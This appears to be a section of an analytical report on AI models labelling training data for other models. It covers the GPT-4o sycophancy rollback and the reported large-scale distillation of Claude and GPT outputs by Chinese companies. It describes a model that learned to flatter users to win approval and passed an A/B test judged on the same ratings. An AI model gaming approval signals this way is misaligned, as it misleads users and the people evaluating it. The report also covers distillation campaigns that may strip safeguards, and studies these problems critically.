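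OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discouraged the behaviour. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

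The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in the test for the same reason that it did well in training. The Meta and Yale researchers had a similar problem when their policy's tricks also worked on the gold-standard judge. OpenAI's expert testers provided a different source of evidence, and their unease turned out to be justified.

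After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including those involving hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an optional trial phase for interested users, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It was also revising how it used feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction. OpenAI announced these measures within days of the rollback, when it was too early to know whether they would work. The goblins, a harmless verbal tic, later reached users too, but the new tests weren't meant to catch that kind of behaviour.

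The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence about model-generated labels than the goblin case because users supplied the ratings. Users rate only answers they have already seen, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every new rollout, so OpenAI presumably trained a reward model to predict the ratings, though it does not describe this step. If so, the policy could have exploited the reward model's errors as well as users' real preference for agreement. OpenAI mentions only the users' preference.

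The lesson about combining rewards applies to both human and model labels. The case is also a reason not to treat human approval as the gold standard by default. According to OpenAI, the existing reward had restrained the flattery, and a more direct measure of what users liked helped produce it.

### Training on a rival's model

A developer can also label data with a competitor's model. The licences of open-weight models often permit this, as with the teacher models NVIDIA used, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems.

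In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of breaking its rules by generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, which focused on coding and tool use. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot AI's 3.4 million exchanges covered coding, data analysis, vision and computer use.

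DeepSeek accounted for only a little over 150,000 of the exchanges, but Claude supplied several kinds of label in them. It wrote reasoning for finished answers and answered politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. It also graded answers against rubrics, which Anthropic describes as using Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek trained on those grades, its model learned from Claude's judgements as well as from the text Claude wrote.

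Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but outsiders can't check this because it hasn't published the underlying records. Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation by Chinese firms, and that all three American companies considered it a breach of their terms of service. OpenAI has suspected distillation since early 2025, when it investigated DeepSeek. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked a core group of the users to Moonshot (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*).

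Anthropic's September 2026 report named seven companies, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The report attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times the total Anthropic had reported for that company in February.

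These counts are a poor measure of training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot passed off the answers as Kimi's. The companies may have saved those answers for training, but some of the traffic may only have served customers. Anthropic makes a more specific claim about Alibaba, saying that it turned records of Claude's reasoning into SFT data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure, which would improve its models without Claude labelling any data.

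The companies have said little in public about these accusations. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Z.ai, another of the seven, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting with American officials in July. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

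That account of the meeting comes from an American official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which provide evidence independent of the accusers. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and having GPT-4o mini translate them. The resulting 10,750 examples in two languages helped train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate multilingual training material for smaller Qwen models.

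These papers confirm that Chinese researchers, including some at one of the companies that Anthropic accuses, have used American models to label data. But the papers describe research projects, and 10,750 examples is few compared with the millions in NVIDIA's pipeline. They don't show what went into the companies' flagship models.

The practice also occurs outside China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* cites OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. An admission in court is stronger evidence than a competitor's analysis of its own traffic, though it doesn't show how much the data helped.

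The newest claims are the least certain. In October 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on output from GPT-6 Astra to train DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK notes that the report rests largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published server logs or training data to support it. Similar outputs would not prove the claim, since two models can also resemble each other if they learned from the same public text or from a third model.

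### How much the data contributed

American officials think distillation explains most of the progress of six China-based AI companies. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But training on a large dataset can have a small effect, for example when the student model can already do what its teacher can.

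Some of the dates also conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. This may be a drafting error, but it makes the list less reliable as evidence of which data DeepSeek used to train which model.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, had been more cautious in April. She told the Senate committee that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that public information did not show how much this helped them. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they are so close behind American companies, because it supplies training data and a developer still needs algorithms, computing power and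 the skill to use them. Two people familiar with Chinese developers made much the same argument to Reuters.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written by a member of the Olmo 3 team in response to Anthropic's February claims, tries to estimate how much distillation contributed. The author considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. That would be enough to improve a model's post-training substantially, since the SFT dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion.

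The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. The agencies refer only to "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges for all six companies, which, taken literally, suggests much shorter exchanges. Interconnects also cautions that quantity is a crude guide, because some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. The experiments on choosing a teacher for reasoning support this, since the teacher with better benchmark scores did not always produce the better student.

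The author also argues that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, where most of the compute goes into generating rollouts. The student has to write those rollouts itself, so Claude's completions can't replace them. Claude's grades, however, could supply the reward for the student's rollouts, so the argument limits the value of Claude's completions more than the value of its grades. The author thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude's grades this way during a live training run, but DeepSeek could still have used them to select SFT data or train its own reward model.

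His verdict on DeepSeek applies to the February figures. If a large share of the 12.1 million exchanges in July went into training, "negligible" might no longer be accurate. The most informative test would be to train the same student model with and without Claude's data and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run that test on their own models, and publishing the results would mean admitting they had the data.

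A model's labels can also influence models beyond the first student. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which NVIDIA then used as a teacher for Nemotron 3.5 Super. If so, Super may have learned partly from Claude indirectly, although NVIDIA had openly chosen a different teacher. This would also complicate Super's evaluations, because an Anthropic model was one of the judges for GDPval. In the preference leakage experiments, judges still favoured models influenced by their own answers, even when that influence had passed through a second round of distillation.

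### Do the students lose safeguards?

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a student model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. In February, it wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but it described no test of this. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) made the narrower claim that developers can copy capabilities without creating "proportionally robust safeguards" of their own.

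A student model probably won't learn all of its teacher's safeguards. A dataset of coding solutions contains few requests that a model should refuse, so a student trained on it has little chance to learn when to refuse. Some safeguards are also separate from the teacher, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, and the student can't learn these by imitating the teacher's answers.

However, the same would be true of permitted distillation from an open model, or of reinforcement learning on coding problems with no teacher. In each case the developer has to add safety training and other protections separately. A student model can also learn to refuse if its training data includes enough of the teacher's refusals. The finished model's safety therefore depends largely on what its developer does besides distillation, and on whether users can remove the protections from published parameters.

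Anthropic cites GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, as an example. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop it. According to Anthropic's September report, Z.ai gave up trying to extract cyber capabilities from Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete exploits. Such capability makes weak safeguards more dangerous, but the assessment doesn't show how often GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests or how much of its ability came from American models.

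A proper test would give two copies of one base model the same safety training and train only one of them on Claude's completions. Researchers could then measure whether the distilled copy complied with more harmful requests and whether it carried them out more competently. Without such a comparison, the claim that distillation itself removes safeguards is plausible but unproven.

### Defences that make outputs less useful

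Companies can try to make their models' outputs less useful for training. The American agencies recommend varying responses to suspected distillers, limiting the depth of reasoning, or mixing styles and lines of reasoning while keeping the information correct, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic has concentrated on protecting the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. It says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, with a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The estimated reduction covers only the extraction that Anthropic can detect, and it doesn't measure how much worse the resulting students are. Anthropic has also lost significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of the defences, and it acknowledges on a support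 page that developers had legitimate reasons for some of the edits to conversations that it now blocks. The main objection to all these measures is that students' developers can adapt. They can filter out or rewrite altered answers, and the agencies say that Chinese companies already check outputs for signs of countermeasures. They can also change teachers, as DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly did when they turned from Claude to GPT-6 Astra. The Qwen teacher that researchers retrained to harm its students was not tested against such adaptation. It also harmed them through token probabilities on the student's own text, whereas a student of Claude learns mainly from Claude's written answers.
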